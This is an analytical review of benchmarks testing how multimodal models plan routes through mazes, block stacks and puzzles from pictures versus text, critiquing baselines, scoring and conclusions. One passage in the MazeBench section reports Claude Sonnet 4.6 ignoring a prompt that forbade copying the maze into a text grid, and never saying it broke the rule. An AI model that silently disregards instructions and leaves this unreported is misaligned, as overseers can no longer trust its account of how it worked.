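Each score in the next two tables comes from 100 questions, except the last row of the first table, which is a calculation.

| Mazes solved (%) | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 | 6×6 | 7×7 | 8×8 |
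|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93 | 81 | 62 | 41 | 30 | 27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71 | 56 | 56 | 27 | 18 | 28 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 68 | 58 | 35 | 24 | 18 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45 | 33 | 20 | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Direct route that ignores the holes | 82 | 72 | 63 | 56 | 50 | 44 |

| Success (%) | Blocks, 1 move | 3 moves | 5 moves | 7 moves | Collision | Street map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
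| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85 | 49 | 18 | 7 | 44 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89 | 57 | 33 | 44 | 49 | 11 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 71 | 33 | 12 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 45 | 6 |

Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 both averaged 45% overall in Wu and colleagues' tests, but Gemini did better on the mazes (56% to 43%) and Claude did better on the block problems (56% to 40%). Their predecessors from about a year earlier, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, averaged 12% and 15% overall.

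The last row of the maze table shows how the earlier baseline, a model that locates the player and the goal but does not detect holes, would do on VSP's random boards. A direct route of d moves passes through d − 1 cells between the player and the goal. Each of these cells is ice with probability 0.8, so the whole route is safe with probability 0.8^(d − 1). The figures in the table are this probability averaged over all positions of the player and the goal. The true figures are slightly higher because the generator discards boards with no safe route.

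Gemini 2.0 beat this blind strategy only on the two smallest boards. None of the other 12 models in the study beat it at any size. Missing the holes therefore can't be the only reason the models fail. A model that solves 27% of the 8×8 boards must often misplace the player or the goal, miscount its moves, or steer around holes that aren't there.

### Collision and the street map

The collision scores rank the models differently from the maze scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, came within four points of Claude 3.7 on collisions but solved only half as many mazes, plausibly because the collision problem requires finding three positions and doing two divisions but no planning. One model scored only 2% on collisions, far below what guessing would score on the yes-or-no part, so the grader probably also checks the two arrival times.

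The best score on the street map was 11%. Wu and colleagues group this task with the collision problem as evidence that models struggle in dynamic and realistic settings, and they blame the irrelevant symbols on the map. But the street map differs from the maze in more than realism. The model has to count crossroads instead of avoiding holes, the markers are letters among street names, and the answer is a set of distances instead of a list of single moves. The prompt also warns the model not to work out the distances from the street numbers. Any of these differences could explain the low score, and without sub-tasks or a text version of the map, there is no way to tell which does.

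The block results suggest that realistic images aren't the main obstacle. Gemini 2.0 named the right block in 95% of the photo-realistic pictures, but it answered only 66% of the single-cell questions about cartoon mazes correctly, and random guessing would get 50%.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of appearance on its own once, by redrawing the mazes as plain black-and-white grids. GPT-4o's score rose from 58% to 65% and Qwen2.5-VL's from 33% to 46%, modest gains that leave both models far below the human score. A fair test of the street map's appearance would redraw the same streets as a plain grid and keep the question and answer format.

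### What the sub-tasks found

| Accuracy (%) | Maze: single cell | Maze: player and goal | Maze: whole map | Maze: move list | Blocks: single block | Blocks: two blocks | Blocks: whole scene | Blocks: move list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66 | 91 | 96 | 80 | 95 | 96 | 99 | 76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72 | 88 | 97 | 79 | 94 | 84 | 99 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 67 | 58 | 74 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 76 |
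| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58 | 62 | 31 | 50 | 53 | 46 | 79 | 56 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models have flaws in reasoning but are limited more by perception. Surprisingly, the two best models did much better on the whole maze map than on a single cell of it. On 8×8 boards, Gemini 2.0 picked the right text map 92% of the time, but its answers about single cells were no better than a coin toss (47%).

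The answer choices explain most of this. Two of the four text maps have the wrong size, so a model can eliminate them by counting rows. The third wrong map has the right size but a different arrangement. In the prompt's worked example, the player's position alone is enough to rule it out. A score of 96% shows that a model can read the size of the board and find the player, but not that it can find the holes.

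The relation question has a different problem. Wu and colleagues put random guessing at 25%, but there are eight possible answers (above, above left, left and so on), so the real figure is lower. Some models also seem to have misunderstood the question. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, scored 27% with no examples and 69% with four, although the pictures were no easier. The same four examples raised its planning score only from 26% to 29%.

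The sequence question gives the best clue about where reasoning goes wrong. Accuracy hardly falls as the list of moves gets longer. Gemini 2.0 answered correctly on about 83% of single moves and 79% of nine-move sequences, and Claude 3.7 on about 77% and 80%. If models lost track of the player along the way, longer sequences would produce more errors, so most of the errors probably happen before the first move, when the model reads the board.

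Wu and colleagues print two of Claude 3.7's failures on the blocks, one of perception and one of planning. In the first, it mistook an orange block on top of a stack for the bottom one, so it tried to move the red block, which was under the orange one. In the second, it read both pictures correctly. Five blocks stood separately on the table, and the goal was a stack of green, yellow, red and orange, from bottom to top. This takes three moves: yellow onto green, red onto yellow, then orange onto red. Claude first put orange onto red, then tried to put yellow onto red, which is illegal because orange was already there.

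### A test of the diagnosis: fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternLM-XComposer2, on 10,000 examples for each task. The maze results don't fit the idea that the sub-tasks measure the parts of planning, which implies that a model that learns to plan should also have learned those parts.

| Accuracy (%), maze | Single cell | Player and goal | Whole map | Move list | Planning |
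|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, before | 49 | 27 | 21 | 54 | 5 |
| LLaVA, after | 53 | 99 | 51 | 93 | 60 |
| InternLM, before | 48 | 27 | 29 | 58 | 11 |
| InternLM, after | 52 | 59 | 91 | 59 | 17 |

LLaVA went from solving 5% of the mazes to 60%, while its answers about single cells stayed near chance. InternLM, by contrast, learned to match whole maps 91% of the time but still solved only 17% of the mazes.

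One reason is that the columns show results from separately trained copies of a model. Wu and colleagues trained a new copy for each task, so the copy of LLaVA that plans routes never practised the single-cell question. The questions also require different skills. To check row 3, column 3, a model has to count rows and columns, but to follow a route it mostly has to see what is next to the player.

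LLaVA's 60% on planning could also mean that it had learned only to find the player and the goal. Averaged over the six board sizes, a direct route that ignores the holes succeeds about 61% of the time. Two of LLaVA's other scores fit this explanation. It scored 99% on the positions of the player and the goal, but 51% on whole maps, where counting the rows gives 50%.

The 93% on move lists doesn't fit the other results. A model has to see the holes to judge whether a route is safe, unless the lists themselves reveal the answer, for instance because the program builds safe and unsafe lists differently. Testing models on the lists without the picture would show whether they do, but Wu and colleagues don't report that test.

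On the block tasks, fine-tuned LLaVA scored 100% on every sub-task and 97% on planning, up from 1%. Memorisation may have helped, because LLaVA trained on 10,000 examples for each task, and six colours and three to five blocks allow only 4,361 arrangements if the left-to-right order of the stacks doesn't matter. InternLM, with the same amount of data, reached only 9% on planning.

The low starting scores are partly due to input length. LLaVA was trained with a context of 2,048 tokens, and every question includes several pictures of 576 tokens each. Part of what it learned from fine-tuning may have been how to handle longer inputs.

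### Replacing the picture with text

Wu and colleagues also tested the models without images, replacing each maze with a list of coordinates or a table of symbols, and each picture of blocks with a list of the stacks. Scores rose on every task, which they take as evidence that perception is a key factor. Gemini still did badly on the tasks that need reasoning. The paper shows the gains only in a bar chart, without exact numbers.

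Zhang and colleagues measured the gain in November 2026 by running newer models on VSP's mazes and blocks. The base version of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved 98.0% of the mazes from text and 49.3% from images, a gap of 48.7 points. It can clearly plan these routes once it knows the board, so for this model the mazes now test whether it can read the board from an image. From images, it still solves fewer mazes than it would by taking a direct route and ignoring the holes.

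Results on the single-cell question again differ from those on the main task. The same model answered it correctly 91.2% of the time from text and 73.3% from images. With text, the model did better at solving whole mazes than at saying what was in one cell, so the single-cell question can't be just a component of maze solving.

Zhang and colleagues expanded the blocks scenario into five steps and asked every question twice, once with the image and once with an exact text description. They added one sub-task, which asks for the position of a named block, and scored VSP's questions about single moves separately from those about longer lists of moves. The last step uses VSP's grader and the same four plan lengths.

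| Accuracy (%), image / text, November 2026 | Colour of a block | Position of a block | One move legal? | Several moves legal? | Full plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.5 |
| GPT-6.1 | 96.7 / 100 | 96.7 / 100 | 98.0 / 99.0 | 90.7 / 96.7 | 82.0 / 91.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 95.3 / 100 | 96.7 / 100 | 93.0 / 99.0 | 93.3 / 94.0 | 63.5 / 69.0 |
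| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 87.3 / 100 | 85.3 / 100 | 83.0 / 98.0 | 76.7 / 96.0 | 32.0 / 52.5 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash solved every planning problem from the images. Less than two years earlier, the best model, Claude 3.7, averaged 56% over the same plan lengths. GPT-6.1 still scores 9.5 points lower when it has to see the blocks in an image (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 15.5). Zhang and colleagues ran only the small Qwen model on the VSP mazes, so neither model's score on them is known. They also left out the collision problem and the street map, so the 11% score on the street map is from early-2025 models and may be far out of date.

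Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking mainly struggles with planning on the blocks and with seeing on the mazes, so neither "can't see" nor "can't plan" describes it in both scenarios. On the blocks, working from an image instead of text lowers its accuracy by 12.7 points for naming a colour and by 20.5 for a full plan, as small misreadings add up. But even with a perfect description of the stacks, it finds only 52.5% of the plans, so it loses more accuracy to planning than to seeing. On the mazes, almost all of its errors disappear when it gets a text description instead.

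Text isn't always easier either. MiniCPM-V 4.6, another small open model, named the right colour 61.3% of the time from images but only 12.0% from text, which is below chance. It must have had trouble with the format of the text description, so the gap between its two scores is a poor measure of how well it perceives images.

### Models trained on the VSP mazes

VSP's mazes have also become a yardstick for models that reason in pictures. *LatentUM* (2026) presents a model that predicts the next board as a set of internal visual features, which it can read back directly without first turning them into pixels. The paper reports scores for the four smaller board sizes, 3×3 to 6×6:

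| Mazes solved (%), 3×3 to 6×6 | Average | 6×6 only |
|---|---|---|
| LatentUM, new board after every step | 99 | 97 |
| LatentUM, whole route drawn once | 85 | 71 |
| Mirage | 76 | 51 |
| ThinkMorph | 76 | not given |
| InternVL3.5 38B, not tuned | 20 | not given |
| MVoT | 11 | 3 |
| InternVL3.5 8B, not tuned | 8 | not given |
| Direct route that ignores the holes (calculated) | 68 | 56 |

MVoT did well when Li and colleagues gave it the moves and asked for the outcome. Here it has to find the moves itself, and it solves almost none of the problems.

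Mirage and ThinkMorph score 76%, far above the untuned models but only 8 points above a strategy that ignores the holes (bottom row of the table). On 6×6 boards, Mirage scores below that strategy. But no model could reach the 99% score without seeing the holes.

It is less clear how much of that result comes from updating the board after every step. The step-by-step version was trained on 18,000 examples and the version that draws the route once on 6,000, so the 14-point difference could reflect both the method and the amount of data. ThinkMorph is a closer comparison because it was trained on the same 6,000 examples as the 85% version, but the 9-point gap between them could still come partly from their different starting models.

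## MazeBench: how models arrive at a correct route

VSP scores only the final plan, not how the model reached it. Rodríguez Salgado built MazeBench, a set of 110 maze pictures used in *From Pixels to BFS*, to study models' methods as well as their scores. The paper came out in March 2026, and a later revision added newer models. Rodríguez Salgado concludes that models solve these mazes by copying the picture into text and searching the copy step by step, so a high score is not evidence of visual planning. The evidence for copying is good for some models but only indirect for the best ones. The claim about visual planning depends on how people solve mazes, which the study did not measure.

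### Nine groups of mazes

Each picture shows a board of square tiles with a start, a goal, walls and sometimes traps. Most of the groups vary one thing:

| Group | Mazes | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | 8 | nothing; empty or nearly empty boards with a straight route |
| Size | 15 | 5×5 to 13×13, always with 25% walls |
| Wall density | 15 | 0% to 45% walls, always 9×9 |
| Traps | 12 | six pairs, with and without traps |
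| No route | 14 | the goal is always out of reach |
| Border | 10 | five pairs, with and without a ring of wall around the edge |
| Combined | 16 | large boards with dense walls, traps and borders |
| Colours | 10 | the same layout in four colour schemes |
| Ultra-hard | 10 | 20×20 boards with 8–25 traps |

The first eight groups make up the core set of 100 mazes, and the ultra-hard mazes have a separate score. The public dataset card, *MazeBench* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026), instead sorts the same 110 pictures into eight families named after their layout, such as "snake", "bottleneck" and "dead ends". A snake-shaped maze could belong to almost any group, so the two schemes are compatible, but a user can't tell a maze's group from its family name.

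The groups are small, so the pairs can reveal a large effect but can't rule out a moderate one. Suppose a model solved all five mazes without a border and failed all five with one. If the border made no difference, and each pair were equally likely to go either way, all five pairs would point in the same direction 1 time in 16. Even the most lopsided result possible in that group would therefore miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

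### Strict scoring

The model has to state in a fixed format whether a route exists, how long the shortest one is, and what its moves are. If the maze has a route, the model gets credit only for giving one of the accepted shortest routes. A safe route with a detour gets no credit, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues accept any safe route on their frozen lakes. If the maze has no route, the model only has to report that the goal is unreachable, but an unfinished answer gets no credit even if the model had already reached the right conclusion.

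*Loopholing All the Way* (2026), a paper on a method of training language models, accepts any shortest route on its 20×20 text mazes, whereas MazeBench accepts only the routes on its list, which is capped at 50. The cap can't have mattered much for the best model on the core set, where it failed only four mazes, but it might have mattered on the 20×20 boards.

### Reasoning effort and tokens

Many current models reason at length in writing before they answer, and developers can often set how much. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* calls this setting reasoning effort and lists levels from "none" to "xhigh". Rodríguez Salgado ran several models at more than one level and counted the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) they produced.

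The table gives scores on the core set. The last column, calculated from the other two, divides the total tokens by 100 mazes instead of by the number solved.

| Model, 2026 | Effort | Solved, of 100 | Tokens per solved maze | Tokens per maze tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 96 | 2,172 | 2,090 |
| GPT-5.5 | low | 92 | 1,096 | 1,010 |
| GPT-5.4 | medium | 91 | 2,913 | 2,650 |
| GPT-5.4 | low | 85 | 1,710 | 1,450 |
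| Gemini 3.1 Pro | default | 79 | not given | not given |
| Gemini 3 Flash | default | 53 | 15,171 | 8,040 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | low | 31 | 13,189 | 4,090 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | medium | 29 | 17,239 | 5,000 |
| *Always answering "no route"* | | *28* | | |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 15 | 668 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 12 | 782 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 6 | 14,313 | 860 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 4 | 22,818 | 910 |

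The most striking result is GPT-5.5's jump from 15 of 100 mazes solved with reasoning off to 92 at low effort. With reasoning off, the model writes about 100 tokens per maze, barely enough for the answer itself. At low effort it writes about 1,000. Medium effort doubles that but solves only four more mazes, a difference small enough to be chance.

Rodríguez Salgado treats tokens per solved maze as a measure of efficiency, but the measure depends on accuracy as well as token use. Opus 4.6 has the highest figure in the table, 22,818 tokens, because it solved only four mazes. It wrote less than half as many tokens per maze attempted as GPT-5.5 did at medium effort. Gemini 3 Flash used 14 times as many tokens per solved maze as GPT-5.5 at low effort, but only eight times as many per maze attempted.

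The settings also differ between companies. Rodríguez Salgado says Gemini 3 Flash has no reasoning setting that users can change, but according to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, developers can set it to minimal, low, medium or high, with high as the default. So the table compares Gemini at high with GPT-5.5 at low and medium, which accounts for some of Gemini's extra tokens.

### Always answering "no route"

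Of the 100 core mazes, 28 have no route to the goal. Fourteen of these are in the group without routes, and the other 14 are scattered through the other groups. A program that always reported the goal as unreachable, without looking at the pictures, would therefore score 28.

Opus 4.7 scored 31 and 29 in its two runs, but these totals don't show that it can read a maze. It may have found routes through some 30 mazes, or it may have answered "no route" nearly every time, and the scores would look the same. Rodríguez Salgado notes that Opus 4.7 solved about eight times as many mazes as Opus 4.6 and infers that the newer model reads grids much better. But a model could gain those 27 mazes without reading any better, by switching from "there is a route" to "there is no route" whenever it was unsure. The Opus 4.6 run also had reasoning off, while both Opus 4.7 runs had it on.

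The models at the bottom of the table score below 28 because they do the opposite. GPT-5.4 with reasoning off recognised only three impossible mazes, so at least nine of its 12 correct answers must have been real routes.

With medium effort, GPT-5.4 still called six impossible mazes reachable. That leaves at most 22 correct "no route" answers among its 91, so it found the route in at least 69 of the 72 mazes that had one. For this model, then, impossible mazes were the harder kind (79% against 96%). That makes sense. To find a route, a model needs to read correctly only the cells along it, but to show that no route exists it has to read a complete barrier, and one imagined gap is enough to open a false way through. (Rodríguez Salgado also gives a detection rate of 93% for impossible mazes, which doesn't fit six misses in 28 but would fit one miss in the 14 mazes of the "no route" group.)

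Separate scores for mazes with and without a route would remove the ambiguity.

### Copying the maze, then searching the copy

The Claude models wrote out their reasoning in the answer, so Rodríguez Salgado could read it. On an 8×8 maze, Opus 4.6 first labeled each cell, row by row, as wall or open. It then tried a route, identified one of its cells as a wall, went back, tried other routes, counted their moves, and settled on one with 11 moves.

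Rodríguez Salgado calls this breadth-first search in prose, but the printed example looks more like trial and error. Breadth-first search always finds the shortest distance, whereas Opus compared only the few routes it had generated, which doesn't rule out a shorter one.

The copy was often wrong before the search began. Opus 4.6 described a 5×5 maze as 7×7, an 8×8 maze as 10×10, and a 9×9 maze as 11×11. Each time it added two rows and two columns, as it would if it mistook the edge of the picture for a ring of extra cells. An extra ring alone would not make a route wrong, but Opus also put walls in the wrong places. The 9×9 maze has no route, but Opus reported a 14-move route that passed through walls.

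Rodríguez Salgado contrasts this with GPT-5.4, which correctly called the same maze impossible in 2.6 seconds with reasoning off, and takes that as a sign of better visual perception. The example is weak because GPT-5.4 got only three impossible mazes right in that setting, including this one.

To separate copying from searching, Rodríguez Salgado gave two Claude models the correct grid as text, with a different symbol for each kind of cell:

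| Solved, of 100 | From the picture | From the text grid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 (reasoning off) | 80 (low effort) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31 (low effort) | 90 (low effort) |

The Opus comparison isolates the effect of the text grid better than the Sonnet one. Sonnet gained 74 mazes, but it also went from no reasoning to some, a change that can raise scores substantially by itself, as it did for the GPT models. Opus 4.7 ran at low effort both times and still gained 59 mazes, using about half as many tokens per maze with the text grid. Given a correct text grid, it does about as well as GPT-5.4 does from pictures at medium effort, so most of its difficulty is in reading the picture.

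#### Forbidding the copy

Rodríguez Salgado then tried to stop the models from working this way. A second prompt told them not to turn the maze into a grid or run any search in text, and to "look at the image, visually trace the walkable path".

Sonnet 4.6 ignored this restriction. It began by mapping the walls and open cells row by row, as before, and never mentioned that it was breaking the rule. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that a model that cannot follow a restriction may carry on without reporting the problem.

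GPT-5.4 at low effort solved 17 of 20 mazes with the new prompt and 19 of the same 20 with the old one. OpenAI shows developers only a summary of the model's reasoning, and only on request, so nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-5.4 obeyed the new prompt. If it kept copying and searching in private, the result supports Rodríguez Salgado's account. If it obeyed, it solved the 17 mazes some other way, and the account is wrong for that model.

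The visible evidence that all the models use the same two steps comes from Claude models that solved 4 or 6 mazes in 100, while the reasoning of the models that solved most of them is hidden. This is the main weakness in the claim. Rodríguez Salgado infers that the GPT models use the same steps because their scores rise with the amount of reasoning. The rise does show that they need many steps, but a model that traced a route through an internal picture of the maze would also need more steps for a longer route.

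The most likely explanation is still that the models copy the maze into text and then search that text for a route. The models do write text, searching text works well when the copy is correct, and GPT-5.5 can solve few of the mazes without writing anything first.

### The 20×20 mazes

GPT-5.5 at medium effort solved four of the ten ultra-hard mazes. Three of the four had no route, so it found a route in one of the seven mazes that had one. Always answering "no route" would have scored three.

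| Shortest route, in moves | GPT-5.5's answer (medium effort, 2026) |
|---|---|
| 28 | right length, wrong moves |
| 30 | right length, wrong moves |
| 32 | ran out of tokens |
| 37 | solved |
| 40 | ran out of tokens |
| 41 | "no route" |
| 42 | right length, wrong moves |
| none (three mazes) | solved all three |

GPT-5.4 solved three of the ten mazes. It recognised all three impossible mazes but ran out of tokens before finishing its answer on two of them, so it received credit for only one. The other two mazes it solved must have had routes. The newer model scored one higher overall but found one route fewer, though a difference of one route among seven solvable mazes means very little.

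Rodríguez Salgado attributes the failures to long routes needing more searching than the token limit allows. The limit was 8,192 tokens, including the hidden reasoning, and the average answer took 91 seconds, compared with 28.6 seconds on the core set. But only two of GPT-5.5's six failures reached the limit. The model also solved a 37-move maze while failing at 28, 30 and 32 moves, so route length can't fully explain the failures either.

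The three answers with the right length but the wrong moves are odd. For the two shorter mazes, the model could have got the length by counting the rows and columns between start and goal, if the shortest route needs no detour. That can't explain the third answer, because cells on an open 20×20 board are at most 38 moves apart, so a 42-move route must include a detour. The model is also unlikely to have guessed 42. Either GPT-5.5 found the route and made a mistake writing it down, or it gave a correct shortest route that was not among the 50 on the list. Replaying the moves on the board would show which happened.

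MazeBench's token limit is low compared with OpenAI's advice to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer when developers start using these models, which is about three times what MazeBench allowed. OpenAI also warns that a model can use up its allowance before producing a visible answer. The limit may have hurt Gemini more than GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 8,040 tokens per maze on the core set. If the same limit applied to it, most of its answers came close to the cap, and some of its 47 failures may have been unfinished answers. Google lets the model write up to 64,000 tokens.

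The 20×20 result shows what GPT-5.5 could do at medium effort with a small allowance. Rodríguez Salgado didn't report runs at the two higher effort levels.

### How people solve mazes

Rodríguez Salgado argues against calling this visual planning because people supposedly trace a 20×20 maze by eye in seconds, seeing dead ends as a whole instead of trying routes one by one. The study did not measure how long people take, and lists this as future work.

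*Finding your Way Out* (Kadner, Willkomm et al., 2023) timed 16 people as they steered a dot through 25×25 mazes with the arrow keys as fast as they could. They took 89 seconds on average. Averages for the nine mazes ranged from 50 to 130 seconds, and the fastest single solution took 20. Longer routes and more junctions both slowed people down. The mazes were similar to MazeBench's but larger, and the times include pressing a key for every cell. The 89-second average therefore isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 91 seconds, but it does suggest that "in seconds" is optimistic.

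People also need several steps to solve all but the easiest mazes in their heads, according to *Effects of maze appearance on maze solving* (Semizer, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They follow a path, choose at junctions and remember dead ends. The earlier experiments reviewed in the paper found that people take longer when the route is longer or has more turns. Rodríguez Salgado counts the growth in tokens against the models, expecting human-like planning not to need proportionally more computation in this way, but these experiments suggest that people slow down too.

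Semizer and colleagues asked 24 people whether two corners of a 5×5 maze were connected; half of the mazes had no route. People answered in about one second and were wrong 1–2% of the time. Opus 4.6 with reasoning off solved two of MazeBench's eight diagnostic mazes, which have almost no walls. The tasks differ, since the people only had to press one of two keys, but reading a small board is clearly much easier for a person than it was for that model.

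Searching a text copy is a good way to solve a maze. The solver that produced MazeBench's answer key searches its own grid in the same way, and a model that finds the shortest route like this has planned it. Rodríguez Salgado can fairly conclude only that a score of 96 doesn't show that a model plans on the picture itself, and that the score partly measures how much the model may write before it answers.

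The runs with reasoning off are the best evidence for that, because they show how little GPT-5.5 could do without writing anything first. Nobody can repeat them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's *deployment checklist*, that model's lowest reasoning setting is "low", although GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna still offer "none".

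## The same board shown in different ways

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 of MazeBench's mazes from pictures and 90 from a text grid. The size of that gap probably depends on how Rodríguez Salgado chose to write and draw the mazes, so it may not be a clean measure of how much worse the model does with pictures. On one set of puzzles, scores on two drawings of the same boards differed more than scores on the original drawing and a text version.

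### One maze in two text formats

In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the same mazes in two written formats. Their benchmark, SpatialBench, has 50 mazes at each size from 5×5 to 9×9, generated with the maze-dataset library. One format is an adjacency list, which names every pair of neighbouring cells with an open passage between them. The other is a grid of characters, with # for a wall and a dot for open floor. The paper calls the grid "visual", but both formats are text.

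Here is a 3×3 maze in both formats, with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. In the list, (2,1) means row 2, column 1.

```
(2,1)-(3,1)   (1,2)-(1,1)   (2,2)-(2,3)   (3,3)-(3,2)
(2,2)-(1,2)   (2,3)-(1,3)   (3,1)-(3,2)   (2,1)-(2,2)
start (1,1)   goal (3,3)
```

```
#######
#S..#.#
###.#.#
#.....#
#.#####
#....G#
#######
```

The only route is right, down, left, down, right, right. To find it from the list, a model looks up the start, (1,1), which connects only to (1,2), which leads to (2,2). From there it can go to (2,3), which leads only to a dead end at (1,3), or to (2,1), which leads to the goal. Each step requires finding text the model has already seen, without any counting.

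The character grid requires counting. The walls between cells take up characters of their own, so a 3×3 maze becomes 7×7 characters and a 9×9 maze becomes 19×19. The model also receives the rows as one long string, so it has to count a full row ahead to find the character directly below another.

So whoever writes the adjacency list has already worked out where the cells are and which moves are legal. Other formats leave more to the model:

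| Format | What the model gets | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | pixels | contents of each cell, positions, legal moves, route |
| Character grid | contents of each cell | positions, legal moves, route |
| List of coordinates | contents and positions | legal moves, route |
| Adjacency list | legal moves | route |

With a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, three of the four models did far better with the list:

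| Routes correct (%), list / grid, 2026 | 5×5 | 6×6 | 7×7 | 8×8 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 / 34 | 78 / 28 | 80 / 16 | 52 / 16 | 42 / 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 / 26 | 74 / 34 | 60 / 8 | 26 / 14 | 24 / 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 / 30 | 68 / 26 | 40 / 14 | 28 / 14 | 24 / 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 / 32 | 28 / 28 | 24 / 16 | 14 / 18 | 8 / 12 |

Without that prompt, Gemini did better with the grid than with the list, scoring 34% against 8% on 5×5 mazes. Li and colleagues conclude that the models depend on tricks suited to one format and have no general grasp of space.

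The grid scores are suspiciously similar, though. On 5×5 mazes the four models are within eight points of each other, and Gemini scores 34% with or without step-by-step reasoning. If the grids were merely hard to read, better models and longer reasoning should have helped, so something else may be capping the scores. In the one sample grid in the paper, the goal has walls above it and to its left and the edge of the board on its other two sides, so no route reaches it. That grid may be only an illustration, but if the test grids came from the same conversion, some of them had no route to the goal.

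An answer also counts only if it matches the stored route exactly, even though the mazes contain loops and some have several routes. GPT-5-mini's list scores look too low for another reason. It gave the stored route for only 30% of the 5×5 lists, but on lists of the same size it correctly answered every question about which of two points was nearer along the passages. It can evidently trace paths through a list.

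*From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) is a cleaner test, presenting an empty 5×5 board in six text formats with identical information. The model moves one step at a time towards a goal, and any route counts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reached the goal in 66% of trials when it got coordinates in JSON (a standard data format) and in 30% when it got a grid of symbols. Because the board has no walls, the coordinates only spare the model from counting cells, but that was enough to more than double its score. The gap between formats was widest for mid-sized models. The two largest models, with 70 and 90 billion parameters, scored above 74% in every format.

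Character grids also did badly on street maps. In *GROKE* (2026), a study of navigation instructions, a model that read the map as a character grid succeeded 10% of the time, the worst result of any format compared.

### Drawing the same puzzle six ways

Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?*, kept the puzzles the same and changed how they were drawn. They used SPaRC, a set of puzzles modelled on the video game *The Witness*. The player draws one unbroken line along the edges between cells, from a start circle to an exit. The line must follow the rules given by the symbols on the board, such as passing through every dot and separating stones of different colours. People solve 98% of the puzzles.

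The researchers added aids to the picture step by step and tested seven open-weight models on 500 puzzles. The table shows the four strongest:

| Puzzles solved (%), August 2026 | Qwen 3.5 397B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B | GLM 4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 14.4 | 8.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Start and exit marked S and E | 32.6 | 23.0 | 9.2 | 2.6 |
| Row and column numbers along the edges | 16.8 | 12.0 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
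| Both of these | 45.8 | 35.0 | 22.4 | 7.6 |
| Coordinates printed in every cell | 47.8 | 40.0 | 25.0 | 12.8 |
| Coordinates, and words instead of symbols | 48.4 | 37.6 | 26.2 | 10.6 |
| Text only, no picture | 38.0 | 33.9 | 16.6 | 8.4 |

For the largest model, the S and E marks added 18 points and the edge numbers only 2, but together they added 31. This makes sense because the answer is a list of coordinates. A model that finds the start still has to give its row and column, and the edge numbers don't help a model that starts in the wrong place.

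Replacing the symbols with words made them much easier to identify, but the models solved almost the same number of puzzles. The three weakest models solved fewer than 4% of the puzzles with every version of the picture.

Kaesberg and colleagues also checked what was wrong with the failed lines. Averaged over all seven models, only 11.8% of the lines ran from the right start to the right exit on the original picture, compared with about 90% when every cell had coordinates. Other errors hardly changed, with 12–16% of the lines crossing themselves and 32–40% running over a cell that held a symbol, which the rules forbid. Even with the best aids, about half of the lines broke at least one of these basic conditions. Accuracy also fell sharply on the two hardest levels, where a line has to satisfy several interacting symbols.

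#### A blank margin

Adding edge numbers also adds grid lines and a margin for the numbers, and Kaesberg and colleagues tested these two parts separately. Grid lines alone raised the largest model's score from 14.4% to 15.8%. When they added the margin but left it empty, the score dropped to 4.4%, and the smaller Qwen and Gemma models also fell below their scores on the original picture.

The models seem to have counted the empty strip as part of the board. With the blank margin, 17–46% of the start and exit positions were one cell off, compared with 4–5% with the numbers printed. Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake on MazeBench when it added two rows and two columns to each maze. A designer could easily add a white border without thinking about it, and here the border reduced the best model's score by two thirds.

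The format also affected training. Kaesberg and colleagues trained two small Qwen models with rewards for valid lines. The models learned almost nothing from the original pictures, where the 8-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% to 0.4%. On pictures with coordinates and words, it went from 1.2% to 5.8%.

The researchers designed the aids by hand for this puzzle, and each one supplies something the task requires, so some improvement was bound to follow. They did not test closed models such as GPT-5.5, which reads MazeBench's pictures well without aids and might gain much less from them.

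### Grid tests with no picture

Text-only tests show how well models do without an image. At each step, *MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025) gives the model its own coordinates, the goal's coordinates, the distance to the nearest wall in each direction, and a record of the cells it has visited, but no map. The model then chooses one move. Each maze has a single route, and there are five mazes at each size from 5×5 to 15×15.

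OpenAI's o3 solved all of them. It also solved a 30×30 maze but failed at 40×40. None of the other seven models solved anything larger than 12×12. Every failure was a loop in which the model entered the same cell ten times, even though it had the record of visited cells.

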